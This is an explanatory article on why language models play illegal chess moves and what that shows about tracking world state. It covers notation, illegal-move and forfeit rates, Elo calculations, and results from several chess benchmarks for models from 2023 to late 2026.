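# What illegal chess moves reveal about whether language models track world state

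## What a legal chess move requires and how illegal moves are counted

An illegal chess move is one that the rules forbid, such as a bishop passing through a pawn or a knight move that leaves its own king in check. Large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, sometimes play illegal moves in the middle of otherwise fluent games. Researchers study these errors to help determine whether a model that writes convincingly about a situation keeps an internal record of that situation (its world state) and updates the record as things change, or just produces text that resembles what usually comes next. Chess suits this question because its rules are complete, each position follows exactly from the moves before it, and an ordinary program can check every move.

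### How a language model plays

A language model processes text as tokens, which are short pieces such as a word, part of a word, or a few characters of a chess move. Given some text, the network computes a probability for every possible next token. A program then picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the network again. The program may always pick the most probable token (greedy decoding) or draw one at random according to the probabilities (sampling). To make the model play chess, an experimenter gives it the moves of the game so far, or a description of the position, and treats the text it generates as a move.

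A conventional chess program generates its candidate moves from the rules, so it never selects an illegal one. A language model has no such step, and if it learns only from game records, it has to infer legality from statistical patterns in them. *Mixture of Masters* (2026), a paper on chess-only language models, examines this weakness as a target for further training. The number of illegal moves also depends on the decoding method. A network that puts 99% of its probability on legal moves will produce an illegal one about once in a hundred turns under sampling, but might produce none under greedy decoding.

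### Board state and notation

*Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* (Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues, 2021) lists what a model must do to produce a legal move from a list of earlier moves. The model has to infer whose turn it is, represent where every piece stands, select a piece that can move, and choose a legal destination for it.

Under the *Laws of Chess* of FIDE (2022), the international chess federation, a move is legal when it follows every rule on how the pieces move, including the rule against exposing one's own king to check or leaving it in check. Some of these rules depend on earlier moves. Once a king has moved, its side can no longer castle (move the king and a rook together), even if the king returns to its original square. When a pawn advances two squares, an enemy pawn may be able to capture it en passant, as though it had advanced only one, but only on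 the next move. The board state therefore means everything that determines which moves are legal: the piece on each square, the side to move, castling rights and any available en passant capture.

Two notations for moves recur in the research. PGN notation (technically, standard algebraic notation) is the usual written form. It names the piece and its destination, so Nf3 is a knight move to f3, but a pawn move such as e4 has no piece letter. An x marks a capture and a plus sign marks check. UCI notation gives the starting and ending squares, so the same knight move becomes g1f3, and adds a letter when a pawn promotes. The protocol text, *UCI (=universal chess interface)*, gives e1g1 for White's short castling and e7e8q for a pawn promoting to a queen.

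Writing a move correctly in PGN notation requires knowing which moves are legal. When two knights can legally move to the same square, the writer has to add which one moves, as in Nge2. The *PGN-Standard*, the 1994 specification of the format, includes a case with white knights on c3 and g1 that both attack e2. If a black bishop on b4 pins the c3 knight to the king on e1, only the g1 knight can legally move to e2, so the correct text is Ne2.

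A position also has a written form, called FEN, which fits on one line. After the moves 1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 d6 3.Bb5+ it reads:

`rnbqkbnr/ppp2ppp/3p4/1B2p3/4P3/5N2/PPPP1PPP/RNBQK2R b KQkq - 1 3`

The first block describes the board row by row from Black's side, with lowercase letters for black pieces, capitals for white ones and digits for runs of empty squares. The later blocks give the side to move (b), the remaining castling rights (all four), the en passant square (none) and two move counters. In *CHESS-WORLD-MODEL*, Walker and Lyons (2026) turn this information into 75 labels, 64 for the squares and 11 for the rest, and count a predicted state as correct only if all 75 match.

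The form of the input affects what an illegal move can reveal. A model given only the move list has to work out the current position from the moves, while a model given a FEN, which states the position directly, has to read it correctly and apply the rules.

### One position, two kinds of error

In the position above, the white bishop on b5 attacks the black king on e8 through the empty squares c6 and d7. Black has six legal replies. Five block the check (c6, Nc6, Nd7, Bd7, Qd7), and the sixth, Ke7, moves the king out of it. The move ...Nf6 is illegal because it leaves the king in check, but it is also very natural. A black knight stands on g8, f6 is empty, and Black often plays ...Nf6 in this opening when not in check. A player could name the piece on every square and still make this mistake by failing to infer that the bishop attacks the king.

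Toshniwal and colleagues found moves that left the king in check in a small model trained on 200,000 games. They gave the model the square of the piece that the human player had moved next and took the destination the model rated most probable. When the king was in check and another piece had to move, 7 of 26 destinations left the king in check. When the king was not in check and another piece moved, none of 835 destinations exposed it to check. The first group is small, but the difference is too large to attribute to chance.

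Suppose Black replies correctly with 3...c6, and the game continues 4.Ba4 Nf6. A model then plays as though the bishop were still on b5 and captures the pawn on c6. In UCI notation the move is b5c6, which is illegal because b5 is empty. In PGN notation it is Bxc6+, which is legal because a bishop on a4 can also reach c6. The move is bad, since it gives up a bishop for a pawn, but a referee program would accept it, so a legality check would catch the model's mistake only in UCI notation.

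UCI notation can also hide errors that PGN notation exposes. Suppose White's king on e1 can legally move to e2, which UCI writes as e1e2. A model that mistook the king for a rook would write the same four characters for this move, and it would count as legal. In PGN, the model would write Re2, which is illegal because no rook on the board can move to e2.

### Illegal-move rate and forfeit rate

The illegal-move rate is the share of attempted moves that break the rules, while the forfeit rate is the share of games that a player loses because of illegal moves. The two can differ greatly because a game contains many moves. If each move is legal with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that n moves are all legal is pⁿ. The games that Toshniwal and colleagues used average about 75 moves with both sides counted, so 40 is a reasonable number of moves for one player. At 99% legality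 per move, the chance that all 40 are legal is about 67%. At 99.9% it is about 96%, and at 90% it is below 2%. Real errors are not independent, and if they concentrate in a minority of games, more games will be free of illegal moves than the formula predicts for the same average rate.

The number of illegal moves that loses a game is a matter of convention. Under FIDE's rules for human tournaments, the first completed illegal move gives the opponent two extra minutes, and the second normally loses the game. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes the rules on Kaggle Game Arena, a platform where language models play each other. The model receives the FEN and the full move history, and must answer in PGN notation without a list of legal moves. After an illegal move, it is told only that the move was invalid. It gets three retries, and a fourth failure on the same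 turn loses the game. The platform logs each retry as a "rethink" and accepts small notation errors, such as a missing check sign.

Retries can make an unreliable model forfeit far less often without lowering its illegal-move rate. If 10% of a model's attempts are illegal, it would almost never finish 40 turns without retries. With four attempts per turn and independent errors, all four would fail on one turn in 10,000, so the model would forfeit about 0.4% of 40-turn games.

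Assuming that retries are independent is generous here as well. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires in Games*, tested what small models (135 million to 1.7 billion parameters) do after a referee rejects a move in Sokoban, Connect Four or Othello. Rejecting a move the model had been about to play made that move less likely, but greedy decoding still repeated 38% of such moves. Some moves the model would not have played became more likely once they appeared in the transcript, apparently because the model copied their text. The effect varied, and one of the eight models clearly showed the opposite. The 38% figure does not carry over directly, because the games were not chess and the models were tiny. Still, if every retry in the example above failed 38% of the time, the forfeit rate would be about 20% instead of 0.4%.

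Retries also change the denominator of the illegal-move rate. Suppose a model needs four attempts to find a legal move on one turn of a 40-turn game and makes no other error. Its illegal-move rate is 7% per attempt (3 of 43) and 2.5% per turn (1 of 40), and it has no forfeits.

Researchers must also decide whether an answer with no readable move counts as an illegal move. *LLM CHESS* (2025), a benchmark in which models act through text commands, counts the two separately. Of the mistakes it recorded, 62.1% were replies that the program could not parse and 37.9% were illegal moves. Some of the illegal moves came after the model had requested and received the list of legal ones, so they were not simply failures to track the board. In *ChessArena* (2025), another testbed, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 gave 51.1% unreadable answers, 1.6% illegal moves and 47.3% legal moves in one setting. Its failure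 rate there is 1.6% if illegal moves are taken as a share of all answers, 3.3% if they are taken as a share of readable moves, and 52.7% if unreadable answers also count as failures.

### Elo ratings

Studies often report playing strength next to legality, usually as an Elo rating. The system converts the difference between two players' ratings into an expected score, where a win counts 1 and a draw ½:

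E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_opponent − R)/400))

Equal ratings give an expected score of 0.5, and a 200-point lead gives about 0.76. National federations use the same curve, as in the Irish Chess Union's *Basic Rating Formulae*. The formula uses only the difference between ratings, so adding 1,000 points to everyone's rating doesn't change the expected scores. FIDE (2023) therefore describes the scale as arbitrary in its rating regulations. Game Arena sets its lowest-rated model to 0. A rating of 1,300 there isn't comparable to 1,300 at a chess club unless common opponents link the two pools.

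Elo calculations treat a forfeit for illegal moves as an ordinary loss, so the rating combines the quality of a model's moves with its ability to produce legal ones. Changing the rule for retries after illegal moves can therefore change the rating even if the model stays the same.

### Two hypotheses and what lies between them

Language models might play chess by pattern matching, choosing a move because it resembles what followed similar text or positions, without working it out from the board state. Alternatively, they might use an internal board model, which is information inside the network that matches the board state, changes with each move and helps determine the next one. Both explanations predict legal moves in well-known openings, so a game that follows familiar lines without illegal moves gives little evidence about which is correct.

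The two explanations make different predictions in other cases. Pattern matching predicts that illegal moves become more common as games grow less familiar, and that they tend to be moves that would be normal in a similar position, like ...Nf6 in the example. The order of earlier moves could also affect how often illegal moves occur. The orders 1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 d6 and 1.e4 d6 2.Nf3 e5 reach the same position with the same legal moves, but one is far more common in game collections. A player working from an accurate board state should play legal moves equally often after both, and should keep doing so in unfamiliar games. If the network has an internal board model, a researcher should also be able to read the position from its activations and change which moves it plays by altering those activations.

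A model may succeed on human games by memorising openings and common arrangements of pieces. To remove these familiar patterns while keeping the same rules, Walker and Lyons add games to their benchmark in which both sides pick at random from the legal moves, each equally likely.

Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, gave general-purpose models three sets of positions as FEN: 500 well-known opening positions, 500 positions from random legal play and 500 with pieces on random squares. Every model's illegal-move rate rose sharply as the positions became less familiar, as expected if the models relied on pattern matching. But randomly placed pieces probably also produce more checks and pins than a normal opening does, so some of the rise may come from positions in which legality is harder to work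 out by any method.

Both hypotheses could also be partly right, since a model could track part of the board state well and the rest badly. When Toshniwal and colleagues increased the training set from 15,000 games to 200,000, destinations impossible for the type of piece on the starting square fell from 168 in 1,000 to 1. Moves through an obstructing piece fell only from 48 to 10, and moves that left the king in check from 40 to 12. The model needed less data to identify one piece than to do calculations that involve several. Toshniwal and colleagues suggest that in these harder cases the model may be mimicking its training data instead of applying a general procedure.

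A model could also hold accurate information and fail to use it. In *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, Marosi and Antal (2026) trained a chess model on whole games but left out the training signal for every reply to a check, so the model saw those replies but was never corrected for predicting them badly. In held-out positions with the king in check, it put 48% of its probability on moves that were illegal only because of the check, compared with 2% for a fully trained model. Judged by its illegal-move rate, it had barely learned the rule. But when there were several legal replies, the legal reply it ranked highest was the move played in the actual game 64% of the time, compared with 68% for the fully trained model and 30% expected by chance.

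A general sense of which moves are good could explain part of that ranking, so Marosi and Antal ran a stricter test on models that had seen no checks. They paired positions so that, of the same two moves, one was legal only in the first position and the other only in the second. A model with a fixed preference between the two moves would fail every pair. These models preferred the legal move in both positions in 65% to 78% of pairs, with larger models doing better, and fully trained models did so in 93% to 97%. Marosi and Antal also restored the missing signal to the first model, using less than 1% of the training needed from scratch. This moved about a third of the model's probability away from moves that ignored the check, without changing its ranking of the legal replies.

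## Illegal moves and Elo ratings in complete games

The chess-only models described so far were small, and most of the tests examined one move at a time. General-purpose models have also played thousands of complete games against random movers, chess engines and each other. The benchmarks differ in what information they give the model and how many mistakes they allow.

### LLM CHESS

In *LLM CHESS*, the model plays Black and starts every turn in a new conversation, with no record of earlier moves. It can request a board diagram, request a list of legal moves, or make a move in UCI notation. If the move is illegal, the program returns an error message with the position in FEN. The model loses after three failed attempts at a valid reply or ten exchanges without a move. The game is a draw if it reaches 100 moves by each side.

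The first opponent plays random legal moves, and each model played it 30 times. Among the 44 models that won or drew at least one game, failures to follow these instructions ended an average of 71.9% of games for the 29 non-reasoning models and 24.4% for the 15 reasoning models. These averages exclude another 35 models that lost every game this way.

Models that avoided such failures could still play badly. The November 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o had none in its 30 games, but it checkmated the random mover only once and drew 27 times, and its games usually ran to the move limit. o3 won all 30 of its games at medium reasoning effort.

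Many of the failures have little to do with tracking the board. A model could request the position and the list of legal moves, so it could finish any game by copying a move from the list each turn. On average, 65% of abnormal endings came from too many invalid replies and 14% from running out of message exchanges, typically because the model kept requesting the board and the list in a loop. Timeouts and other technical errors caused the remaining 21%.

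Adding other models to handle the replies also helped. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, scored 32.3% against the random mover, counting draws as half a win, and many of its games broke off early. The researchers then had a GPT-4.1 model write the final reply after reading proposals from DeepSeek-R1 and two copies of a smaller GPT-4.1 model. Every game then finished normally and the score rose to 62.9%, although GPT-4.1 scored only 43.8% by itself. The same arrangement raised the score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from 41.9% to 78.9%. Both reasoning models had apparently chosen better moves than their original scores suggested.

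### Estimating a rating from fixed opponents

Beating a random mover says little about strength, so the stronger models also played Dragon, a conventional chess engine with adjustable skill. Its level 1 corresponds to about 250 on the scale of the website Chess.com, and each further level adds 125 points. The method keeps these ratings fixed and finds the rating R at which the model's expected total score equals its actual total:

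Σ (Sᵢ − Eᵢ(R)) = 0

Here Sᵢ is the result of game i (1, ½ or 0), and Eᵢ(R) is the expected score from the Elo formula. The solution is the maximum-likelihood rating, the one that makes the observed results most probable. A model that wins every game has no such rating, because a higher value always fits its results better. The benchmark's public *LLM Chess Leaderboard* leaves such a model's rating blank.

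At low reasoning effort, o3 scored 122.5 points in 197 games against levels 1 to 5 and level 10. The formula predicts 122.4 points for a player rated 723. The benchmark adds 35 rating points because the model always plays Black, which brings its rating to 758. The average Chess.com player is rated about 611.

A single rating fits o3's individual results poorly. A player rated 723 should score 94% against level 1 and 46% against level 5, but o3 scored 82% and 72%. Its results against level 1 alone would give a rating of about 546, and those against level 5 alone about 948. The benchmark's formula for the 95% confidence interval gives only about 65 points either side of 758 because it assumes that the Elo curve and the engine's ratings are correct. At least one seems to be wrong here. Against level 10, rated 1375, o3 scored one point in 33 games.

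### Kaggle Game Arena

Kaggle Game Arena opened in August 2025 with a knockout tournament between eight models. A model loses the game if it fails four times on one turn to produce a legal move. Pinhata (2025) reports in *Grok 4 Dominates AI Chess Tournament Day 1* that all four first-round matches ended 4–0. Kimi K2 forfeited all four of its games to o3, and none lasted more than eight moves. Only two of the four games between o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 ended in checkmate. The match between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Opus was the only one with more checkmates than forfeits.

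Kimi K2's written comments suggest two sources of error. In some games it located the pieces correctly but got their movements wrong, and in others it misread the position. It played good moves while following known openings, as pattern matching predicts, and failed soon after leaving them. Later rounds must have gone better, since *The Spectator*'s chess column reported that most of the games ended in checkmate.

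Four games are too few to rank two models, so the leaderboard was based on a separate competition in which every model played every other. Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* announced more than a hundred games per pair, but a later statement from the organisers, quoted by Chessdom, says 40 or more.

Kelly (2026), a product manager at Google DeepMind, reports in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* that Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash had the highest ratings by February 2026 and had improved significantly over the Gemini 2.5 generation. Kelly attributes the models' play to pattern recognition and intuition, and notes that their written reasoning mentions piece mobility, pawn structure and king safety. Such text is weak evidence about how a model selects moves, because a model can write about king safety without using it to choose a move.

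### chessbench.ai and its coherence score

The benchmark chessbench.ai publishes a coherence score, which multiplies the share of moves that are legal by the share of games without an illegal move. It is unrelated to several projects with similar names, including a dataset of 10 million games annotated by the chess engine Stockfish and *LLMCheesBench*, a tool for scoring a model's moves in single positions, whose command was once called chessbench.

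*ChessBench* (2026), a document on a York University server, reproduces chessbench.ai's figures from July 2026. Its listed author is the chatbot Claude.ai, so the figures are second-hand and small differences between them should carry little weight. The highest coherence scores were 0.915 for GPT-5.4, 0.890 for GPT-5.5, 0.810 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.764 for Claude Fable 5 and 0.716 for o3.

Because neither factor can exceed 1, a coherence of 0.915 means that at most 8.5% of GPT-5.4's games contained an illegal move. For o3 the limit is 28.4%. These are also upper limits on forfeits, since a model that is allowed retries may make an illegal move without forfeiting the game.

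The true shares are probably close to the limits. If errors are independent and a game has 40 moves, a coherence of 0.915 corresponds to 99.8% legal moves and 91.7% clean games. The share of clean games therefore determines almost the whole score, and multiplying by the share of legal moves mostly counts the same errors again.

### Results for models from late 2026

The most recent results come from *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating*, a separate project that includes models released in November 2026. Each model receives the FEN, a text diagram, the move history and its own earlier reasoning, and answers in UCI notation. It gets one retry after an illegal move, and a second illegal move loses the game. The opponents include other models, a random mover and engines with fixed ratings, such as Maia, a family of neural networks trained to imitate human players of particular strengths.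 The ranking uses Glicko-2, a rating system similar to Elo that also tracks uncertainty, on the scale of the chess website Lichess.

The table shows a selection of its entries. The fourth column applies the formula pⁿ with n = 40, so it assumes independent errors.

| Model (reasoning effort) | Released | Legal on first attempt | Chance of 40 legal moves in a row | Rating | Games |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
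| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 86.9% | 0.4% | 6 | 204 |
| GPT-4o | November 2024 | 83.5% | 0.1% | −53 | 211 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 92.9% | 5% | 148 | 83 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 99.2% | 73% | 1334 | 27 |
| GPT-5.2 (high) | December 2025 | 99.7% | 89% | 1072 | 62 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (high) | February 2026 | 99.7% | 89% | 2178 | 18 |
| GPT-6 Astra (high) | September 2026 | 99.5% | 82% | 1996 | 61 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (high) | November 2026 | 98.2% | 48% | 1867 | 11 |
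| Gemini 4 Carbon (medium) | November 2026 | 99.8% | 92% | 2243 | 13 |
| Random mover | – | 100% | 100% | 400 | 2,003 |

The share of first attempts that are illegal has fallen from 13% for GPT-4 to 0.5% for GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% for Gemini 4 Carbon. Forfeit rates would fall even further if any two illegal moves lost the game. Assuming 40-move games and independent errors, GPT-4 would forfeit about 97% of its games, o3 about 4%, GPT-6 Astra about 2% and Gemini 4 Carbon about 0.3%. Claude Fable 5.2 would still forfeit about 16%, though its legality figure comes from only 11 games.

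Most of this progress depends on models reasoning before they move. GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, made a legal move on 97% to 98% of its first attempts with reasoning and on 93.1% without it. The main exception is gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a completion model from 2023 that made a legal move on 99.6% of its first attempts.

Playing strength has risen too. Gemini 4 Carbon's rating of 2243 corresponds to roughly 2130 on FIDE's scale by the ranking's conversion, the level of a strong club player. After 13 games, the rating's 95% confidence interval still runs from 2038 to 2449. These results do not fit the chatbot-written document's description of the best language models as novices, which it bases on chessbench.ai's ratings.

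### Why ratings for similar models differ so much

Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest rating on chessbench.ai in July 2026, at 1149. On the Lichess scale, it is rated 2037 at medium reasoning effort and 2178 at high effort, about 900 to 1,000 points higher.

One reason for such differences is that each pool's scale has an arbitrary starting point. The random mover is rated −122 in *LLM CHESS* and 400 on the Lichess scale, where the project assigns it that value. The ratings of o3 are 576 points apart, at 758 in *LLM CHESS* and 1334 on the Lichess scale, but its lead over the random mover is similar in both, at 880 and 934 points. Some of that similarity is probably luck, since o3's confidence interval on the Lichess scale is 510 points wide and *LLM CHESS* tested it at low effort.

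A different starting point would shift every model's rating equally, but the gaps between models sometimes change from one scale to the other. GPT-5.5 is only 30 points behind Gemini 3.1 Pro on chessbench.ai. On the Lichess scale, its ratings at four levels of reasoning effort run from 378 to 523, at least 1,500 points behind Gemini. The frequency of its illegal moves also differs. At most 11% of its games on chessbench.ai contained one, based on its coherence of 0.890. At its legality rates on the Lichess scale, 55% to 73% of 40-move games would contain at least one illegal attempt if errors were independent. Errors concentrated in a few games would narrow this gap, but differences in the prompts or the required notation may also have affected how the model played.

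The information in the prompt also affects the quality of legal moves. When *LLM CHESS* added the game's earlier moves to the prompt, the share of o4-mini's moves that were blunders fell from 11.2% to 1.6%. A blunder is a move that lowers the estimated chance of winning by at least 30 percentage points. The benchmark leaves out earlier moves by default, while the Lichess-scale ranking includes them.

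Some benchmarks list the legal moves, so models have much less need to work out legality themselves, but they sometimes attempt illegal moves anyway. Chess Arena, an open server where models play each other, sends the legal moves with every position. DeepSeek V4 Flash still made 22.7 illegal attempts per 100 moves in its only game there.

Ratings can also depend heavily on how forfeits are treated. Chess Arena keeps one rating that includes all forfeits and another that excludes those from unclear positions. Qwen 3.8 27B forfeited its only game without making an illegal move, and it often exceeded the time guideline for a move. Its rating is 1358 with that game counted and 1500, the starting value, without it. A forfeit in Chess Arena may just mean that the model stopped playing, which doesn't show whether it knew the position.

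Puzzle-based ratings can differ even more from game-based ratings. *How well can LLMs solve chess puzzles?* (2024) tested GPT-4o on 1,000 puzzles. It solved 50.1% of them, which was converted into an "adjusted Elo" of 1790. A later version of GPT-4o has a rating of −53 in complete games on the Lichess scale. The illegal-move rates were fairly similar, at 12.7% of puzzle answers and 16.5% of first attempts in games. But an illegal answer fails only one puzzle, while two illegal moves can lose a complete game however well the model played before them.

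Even within one ranking, a model's rating can depend heavily on its reasoning effort. On the Lichess scale, Gemini 3 Pro is rated 1963 at high effort (51 games) and 623 at medium effort (34 games). A comparison between benchmarks that ignores this setting could be wrong by more than a thousand points, even if the benchmarks use the same rules.

### Illegal moves as an explanation for weak ratings

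The document on chessbench.ai argues that weak ratings are a consequence of illegal moves, and that they need no separate explanation. The Elo formula gives a way to test this. Suppose that a player would score s against its opponents if it never forfeited, and that it forfeits a share f of its games, regardless of how they were going. Its score becomes s(1 − f), and the cost in rating points is:

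400 × log₁₀[(1 − s(1 − f)) / ((1 − s)(1 − f))]

A player who would otherwise score 0.76 but forfeits 20% of games scores 0.61 and loses about 124 Elo points. The loss is only 70 points for a player who would otherwise score 0.5. Given its coherence, Gemini 3.1 Pro could have forfeited at most 19% of games, which would lower its rating by about 118 points if it would otherwise score 0.76. Its rating of 1149 is 1,351 points below 2500, the usual mark of a grandmaster. Although the two ratings are on different scales, forfeits at this rate would explain less than a tenth of the gap.

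The chessbench.ai rankings also count against the claim. GPT-5.4 had the highest coherence, but its rating of 1029 was below those of Gemini 3.1 Pro (1149) and GPT-5.5 (1119), which both produced illegal moves in more of their games.

Forfeits can lower a player's rating far more when the opponents are weak. A player that forfeits 20% of its games cannot average more than 0.8 points per game against anyone, so its rating cannot rise more than about 241 points above that of its opponents. A grandmaster who forfeited that often and played only opponents rated 1,000 would be rated about 1,241.

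GPT-5.5 may be an example of this effect. At its highest reasoning effort, 96.8% of its first attempts were legal on the Lichess scale. If two illegal moves anywhere in a 40-move game lose it, independent errors at this rate would cause forfeits in about 37% of games. A player that forfeited that often but won every other game would score 0.63 against the random mover and have a rating of about 490, close to GPT-5.5's 501. How much of GPT-5.5's weakness comes from illegal moves depends on how often it played opponents as weak as the random mover.

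Forfeits lower the ratings of many older models. About half of the 141 entries in *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating* are rated below the random mover. A model that always played legally would rate that low only if its moves were worse than random ones, so most of these ratings probably reflect forfeits.

The claim fails for models that seldom play illegal moves. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, both at high effort, have the same 99.7% legality, but their ratings are 1072 and 2178, with confidence intervals that do not overlap. At that legality, they would lose fewer than 1% of their games to the two-move rule. In *LLM CHESS*, o3 at low effort lost none of its 41 games against the random mover to instruction failures. Against level 10, it scored one point in 33 games. If it played like a master apart from its forfeits, it would have had to forfeit almost every one of those games to score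 that low.

A weaker version of the claim, that illegal moves and weak play have a common cause, is harder to reject. A model that has lost track of a piece may choose a legal move that is terrible on the real board, such as a capture on c6 by a bishop that it still represented as being on b5. Such a move doesn't forfeit the game, so the calculation above leaves out the harm it does.

Chess puzzles provide a partial check, because they give the model the current position and do not require it to follow a game. Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025) contains 100 positions from computer-generated games, each with one best move according to Stockfish. The model receives only the FEN, may write up to a million tokens, and must submit that move. An illegal move counts like any other wrong answer. When the benchmark appeared in December 2025, the best frontier model solved fewer than 40% of the puzzles.

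Five human players, rated from 1700 to 2400, each tried 20 of the puzzles and solved between 40% and 75%. The players rated 2400 and 2035 both solved 75%, while a player rated 2265 solved 50%. With only 20 puzzles each, the scores have a standard error of about ten percentage points, so they do not reliably rank the players. The samples were also harder than the full set, and the average model scored 5.4 points lower on them.

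An outside audit in October 2026 found that several versions of Claude often used up their token budgets without submitting an answer, so some of the models' early failures were unrelated to chess. Epoch AI then released a second version of the test that prompts a model to continue after an interruption and asks for an immediate move if the model's budget runs out. Epoch AI re-ran every model it could and found broadly similar scores.

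These models did not have to update a board from a list of moves, so updating errors cannot explain the low scores at launch. They could still have misread the FEN or miscalculated the consequences of a move, and a wrong answer is consistent with either mistake.

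## How notation, prompts and chat training change the results

In September 2023 OpenAI released gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a completion model, which only continues the text it receives, whereas chat models such as GPT-4 are also trained to answer users. Slatton (2023) soon reported that the new model played chess at about 1800 Elo. It beat level 4 of Stockfish, which Slatton rated at 1700, and never attempted an illegal move. GPT-4 had earlier lost badly to an engine that looked one move ahead, even though Slatton gave it long instructions, descriptions of the board and room to reason step by step. The new model also beat Carlini, a casual player, while GPT-4 could not get through a game against Carlini without a few illegal moves.

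The result puzzled people because GPT-4 was stronger at most other tasks. The way testers prompted the completion model partly explains it. They gave the model the header of a PGN file, with the names and ratings of two grandmasters, followed by the moves so far. The most likely continuation of such a text is the next move.

### The same errors counted by move and by game

Adam Karvonen had gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct play 150 games against Stockfish and 30 against GPT-4. Of its roughly 8,000 moves, 99.7% were legal. The other 24 or so could have affected at most about one game in seven or eight. GPT-4 did worse, and many of its losses in these games came from illegal moves, according to *Something weird is happening with LLMs and chess by dynomight*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong.

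Mathieu Acher's *Debunking the Chessboard* (2023) gives a more detailed count. The model played 439 games against Stockfish, set to strengths between about 1300 and 2000, and any output that was not a legal move ended the game. This happened in 70 games (16%). The model made 23,066 moves in total, so its illegal-move rate was only 0.3%. The per-game rate is much higher because the games averaged more than 50 moves for each side.

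Most of the 70 outputs were not attempts to move a piece at all:

| Output | Times |
|---|---|
| The result of the game ("1-0", or the start of it) | 53 |
| A promotion that does not name the new piece, such as gxh8= | 6 |
| The start of a written comment | 5 |
| A move that the position does not allow | 6 |

"1-0" means White has won, and the model nearly always wrote it when playing Black. Acher checked 48 of these games with Stockfish and found White either winning by force or far ahead in 44, so the output could be read as a resignation. Another possible reason is that the header in Acher's prompt gave the result as 1-0. When the model played Black, it was continuing the record of a game that Black was going to lose, and records of lost games often stop before checkmate.

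Only six errors were illegal moves in the ordinary sense. They occurred about once every 3,800 moves and in 1.4% of games. Acher describes eight such mistakes, apparently these six and two more from games with random openings. Three moved a pinned piece, three jumped over another piece, one captured a pawn of the model's own colour, and one moved a piece to a square it could not reach.

GPT-4 had an illegal output in 30 of its 94 games against Stockfish (32%) and on 0.66% of its moves, both about twice the rates for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. Acher had already corrected GPT-4's incomplete promotions automatically, and nearly all of its remaining errors were real moves that the position did not allow. If only errors of that kind count, GPT-4's rate per move was more than 20 times that of gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct.

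In Acher's experiment, 12% of games contained an illegal output at temperature 0 (greedy decoding), compared with 29% at temperature 0.8, where the model picks its tokens more randomly. Among the games at temperature 0, the rate was about 9% with the original header and 19% with one that named different players. These differences suggest that both temperature and header wording affect legality, although Acher concluded that neither had a significant effect. Most of the errors with the second header were "1-0", the notation for a White win, so the difference between headers could be explained if the model played Black more often in those games.

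The model's rating was 1696 when illegal outputs counted as losses and 1743 when those games were excluded. Acher's final estimate was about 1750, plus or minus 50. GPT-4's ratings were 1305 and 1371 by the same two methods.

### A prompt that improved ChatGPT's chess

Earlier in 2023, a LessWrong post, *Chess as a case study in hidden capabilities in ChatGPT*, had described a similar effect within a single chat model. People usually played ChatGPT by sending one move at a time. The post described a second method, which used a special opening prompt and then sent the full game record on every turn. With the usual method, GPT-3.5 failed to produce a legal move by move 8 of one game and move 14 of another. With the second method, it won two games without an illegal move, one of them after a deliberately bizarre opening.

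In two more games with the prompt, it took longer to attempt an illegal move. On move 33 of one, while two queens and a rook ahead, it tried to capture its own queen. On move 20 of the other, it tried to move a rook through its own pawn. Regenerating the answer did not help in either case. GPT-4 gained much less from the prompt because it could already play legally for a long time without it.

The post argues that 30 legal moves put it beyond reasonable doubt that ChatGPT had internalised the rules, but several commenters disagreed. One pointed out that a game record is close to a description of the board, because the last move of most pieces names the square they stand on. A model could find many of its pieces by looking back through the text, without updating a board at every move. That method would start to fail once pieces had moved several times or left the board, which is about when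 ChatGPT's games went wrong. Another commenter suggested that the conversation had grown too long for the model to read in full. The author replied that a game record is only about 100 tokens long and that starting a new conversation with the same record led to the same failures.

Others proposed giving the model the position as a FEN. The author had tried having GPT-3.5 keep a FEN up to date, but it made errors from the start and played its first illegal move on move 7. An accurate internal board should have made updating the FEN easier, unless the model had seen too few FENs to write them well.

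Commenters also found odd behaviour in gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. After 1.e4 e5, one of them moved the white king step by step to h3. The model copied each move with its own king, then copied a knight move, and was checkmated on move 9. It seems to have been continuing a symmetrical pattern in the text, but a legality check would give this game a perfect score because all the model's moves were legal.

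The evidence that the prompt itself matters comes from only four games with it and two without. The author's explanation is that a complete game record resembles the chess text in the training data more than a conversation does. This became one of the main candidate explanations for the larger puzzle.

### Training data or chat training

The simplest explanation is that OpenAI's models saw more chess. Willison (2024), in *21st November 2024*, quotes an OpenAI paper stating that GPT-4's training data included games in PGN, all by players rated 1800 or higher. *OpenAI seems to train on >1% chess* reports that two other OpenAI completion models produced chess games when given no prompt, davinci-002 4% of the time and babbage-002 1% of the time. Chess games are short documents, so their share of the training text was probably lower than these percentages.

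Training data can't fully explain the difference, because GPT-4's included the games and it still played badly. Acher blamed chat training and called the comparison the first solid evidence that chat training makes a model worse at a well-defined task. But OpenAI has not published how the training of GPT-4 and gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct differed, and chat training may not be the only difference. An older completion model, text-davinci-003, also produced illegal moves in 72 of its 73 games in Acher's test, so being a completion model isn't enough to ensure legal play.

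In November 2024, the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight tested 13 models against Stockfish's lowest level, and only gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct did well. According to the test rules quoted in a reader's comment under Hackaday's *Playing Chess Against LLMs And The Mystery Of Instruct Models* (2024), Dynomight restricted the open models to legal moves and gave OpenAI's models up to ten tries at a legal move before the program picked one at random. The results therefore measure move quality and give almost no information about how often each model would have attempted illegal moves.

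Dynomight considered four explanations:

- Large models learn chess, and training them to follow instructions destroys the ability.
- gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct trained on more chess games than the others.
- Some network architectures suit chess better.
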